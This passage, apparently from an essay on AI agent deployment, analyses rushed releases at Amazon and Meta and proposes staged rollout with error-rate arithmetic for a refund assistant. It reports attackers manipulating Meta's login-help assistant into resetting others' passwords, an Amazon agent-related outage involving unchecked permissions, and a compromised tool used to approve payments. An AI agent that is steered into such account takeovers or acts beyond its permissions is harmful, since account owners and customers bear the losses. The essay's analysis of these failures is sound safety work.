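Amazon disagrees that AI was to blame. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Amazon is one of the few companies that could check this properly, by counting outages per thousand production changes, with and without an agent, before and after it set the 80% goal. If the outage rate for agents' changes rose as the pressure to use agents rose, that would come close to showing haste caused failures.

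More time before release might not have prevented one of Amazon's shopping outages. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to Fortune (2026). A wiki page that is correct when a team tests an agent can be wrong six months later. To prevent this kind of failure, a company has to maintain the pages for as long as the agent reads them.

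All three cases lacked an ordinary precaution: a test with a hostile user, a review of an engineer's permissions, or an up-to-date page. Each would have taken days at most, so the companies could have taken these precautions and still launched at nearly the same time. That makes haste a weaker excuse, but it may still have been a cause, because people under pressure drop small tasks first. Proving this would require evidence such as a test plan from which a manager had removed the hostile test to meet a launch date, and no such document is public.

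### Learning through release

Companies also have a reasonable argument for releasing early. Meta said in March that it would keep developing the assistant "as more people use it". Isaac and Tan report that after the takeovers, an employee wrote in an internal message, "Security testing is a continuous process".

Real customers do make thousands of requests that no tester imagined. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, acknowledges that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. A feature that shows no failures in testing may also still fail a fair number of times in use. Delaying release also has drawbacks. Reuters reported that Meta released the chatbot because people who lost their accounts had no human support, and every month of further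 testing would have left them without it.

The argument works only if few people are exposed, someone notices the failures, and the deployer can undo them. The arithmetic shows why noticing matters so much. Suppose the shop's assistant makes wrong payments at random, and somebody notices each one with probability v. On average, the shop will have made 1/v wrong payments by the time anyone notices the first:

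- If people notice half of them, that is 2 payments.
- If they notice one in a hundred, it is 100 payments.

Releasing the assistant to fewer customers doesn't change these numbers, since the same 100 wrong payments still happen over a longer period. A small release helps mainly after the first warning. If the full service makes ten wrong payments a day and the shop needs five days to find the cause, it makes another 50 in that time, compared with five at a tenth of the traffic.

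Meta's release did badly on all three conditions. Meta had limited login help to selected cases in the United States and Canada, but attackers could make themselves appear to be in the account owner's region, according to Tangermann, and the victims had never used the tool. For a tool that can reset passwords, the exposure is the number of accounts it can reach, so a pilot with 1,000 users is small only if the tool can't access anyone else's account.

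The failures were also hard to detect because account thefts and legitimate recoveries both began with a normal password reset. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the flaw was spreading publicly on 31 May, the day Meta discovered it. Meta may therefore have learned of it from outsiders rather than from its own monitoring. Meta could return the accounts, but it could not undo an intruder's access to the messages in them.

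The Kiro outage comes much closer to the optimistic picture. It affected one service and was easy to notice. Amazon restored the service and changed its own rules. Amazon says it reviews such incidents whether or not customers noticed them, so that it can fix problems before they grow. But customers went without the service for 13 hours before Amazon learned to check permissions, which it could have seen beforehand in a settings page.

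A visible failure helps prevent later ones only if someone acts on it in time. Railway knew of a similar loss before the PocketOS deletion but changed its deletion delay only afterwards.

A company also has to apply what it learns from a failure in one product to its other products. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta introduced an agent that lets businesses automate bookings and transactions in the first week of June, while the review of its recovery systems was still under way. The agent may be safe, but the same check could be missing from any feature that acts on an account, so it would have been reasonable to finish looking for that fault before introducing the agent.

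### Releasing one function at a time

A deployer can keep much of the benefit of early release by widening access in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access, increasing it in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The more practical reading of this advice is that a deployer can make a function low-risk by capping it and making it reversible, which is possible for a $60 refund but hardly for disclosing a medical record. A strict reading would rule out paying refunds at all.

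The guidance gives no numbers, and without them a staged release can become a full release carried out slowly. In its March announcement, Meta said it would deploy its new AI systems for content moderation once they consistently performed better than its existing methods. It gave no such condition for login help, which it said would expand to more countries and situations "soon". Meta may have had stricter conditions internally. As evidence of the assistant's quality, it said that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. That doesn't show whether the assistant was helping the right people, since a thief who had just received a reset link would presumably have been satisfied too.

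For refunds, the shop could write down something like this before it starts:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest refunds while employees decide | Testers fail to get a refund proposed on an order that isn't theirs, through any channel |
| Limited | Decide a tenth of requests, up to $60, with payment the next day | At most four wrong decisions in 2,000 reviewed requests, and a successful rehearsal of the off switch |
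| Full | Decide all requests up to $60 | None, but too many errors in the weekly sample send it back to the limited stage |

The one-day delay lets the shop reverse mistakes while it is still learning. The attack test comes first because a trial with honest customers cannot replace it.

If the assistant makes at most four errors in 2,000 requests, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%. The trial covers a tenth of the shop's 20,000 monthly requests, so it takes a month. The shop could get the same confidence from 600 requests with no errors, in about nine days. But an assistant with a true error rate of 0.2%, well below the 0.5% limit, would fail that shorter trial about 70% of the time. The managers would then have to reject a good assistant or, more likely, find a reason to overlook the error. The same assistant would pass the longer trial about 63% of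 the time.

The limited stage can also be too small. If it covered 1% of requests, reaching the same 2,000 would take ten months. A team would be tempted to abandon the condition rather than wait that long, so a somewhat larger stage with a firm rule is probably safer.

Each new function should start again at the first stage. A year of correct refunds is little evidence of how the assistant will handle changes to a recovery address, which need different checks and attract different attackers. The shop should also repeat the attack test when it connects something new to an existing function. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a purchasing agent whose owner reviewed its permissions only at launch. Other agents later relied on it, and an attacker who got into one minor tool could approve payments.

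Some functions may never leave the first stage. For example, the assistant could collect evidence from a locked-out owner and propose a new recovery address, and a trained employee would make the change. The owner would wait longer than the five seconds Meta's assistant typically takes to respond, but much less than if no employee were available.
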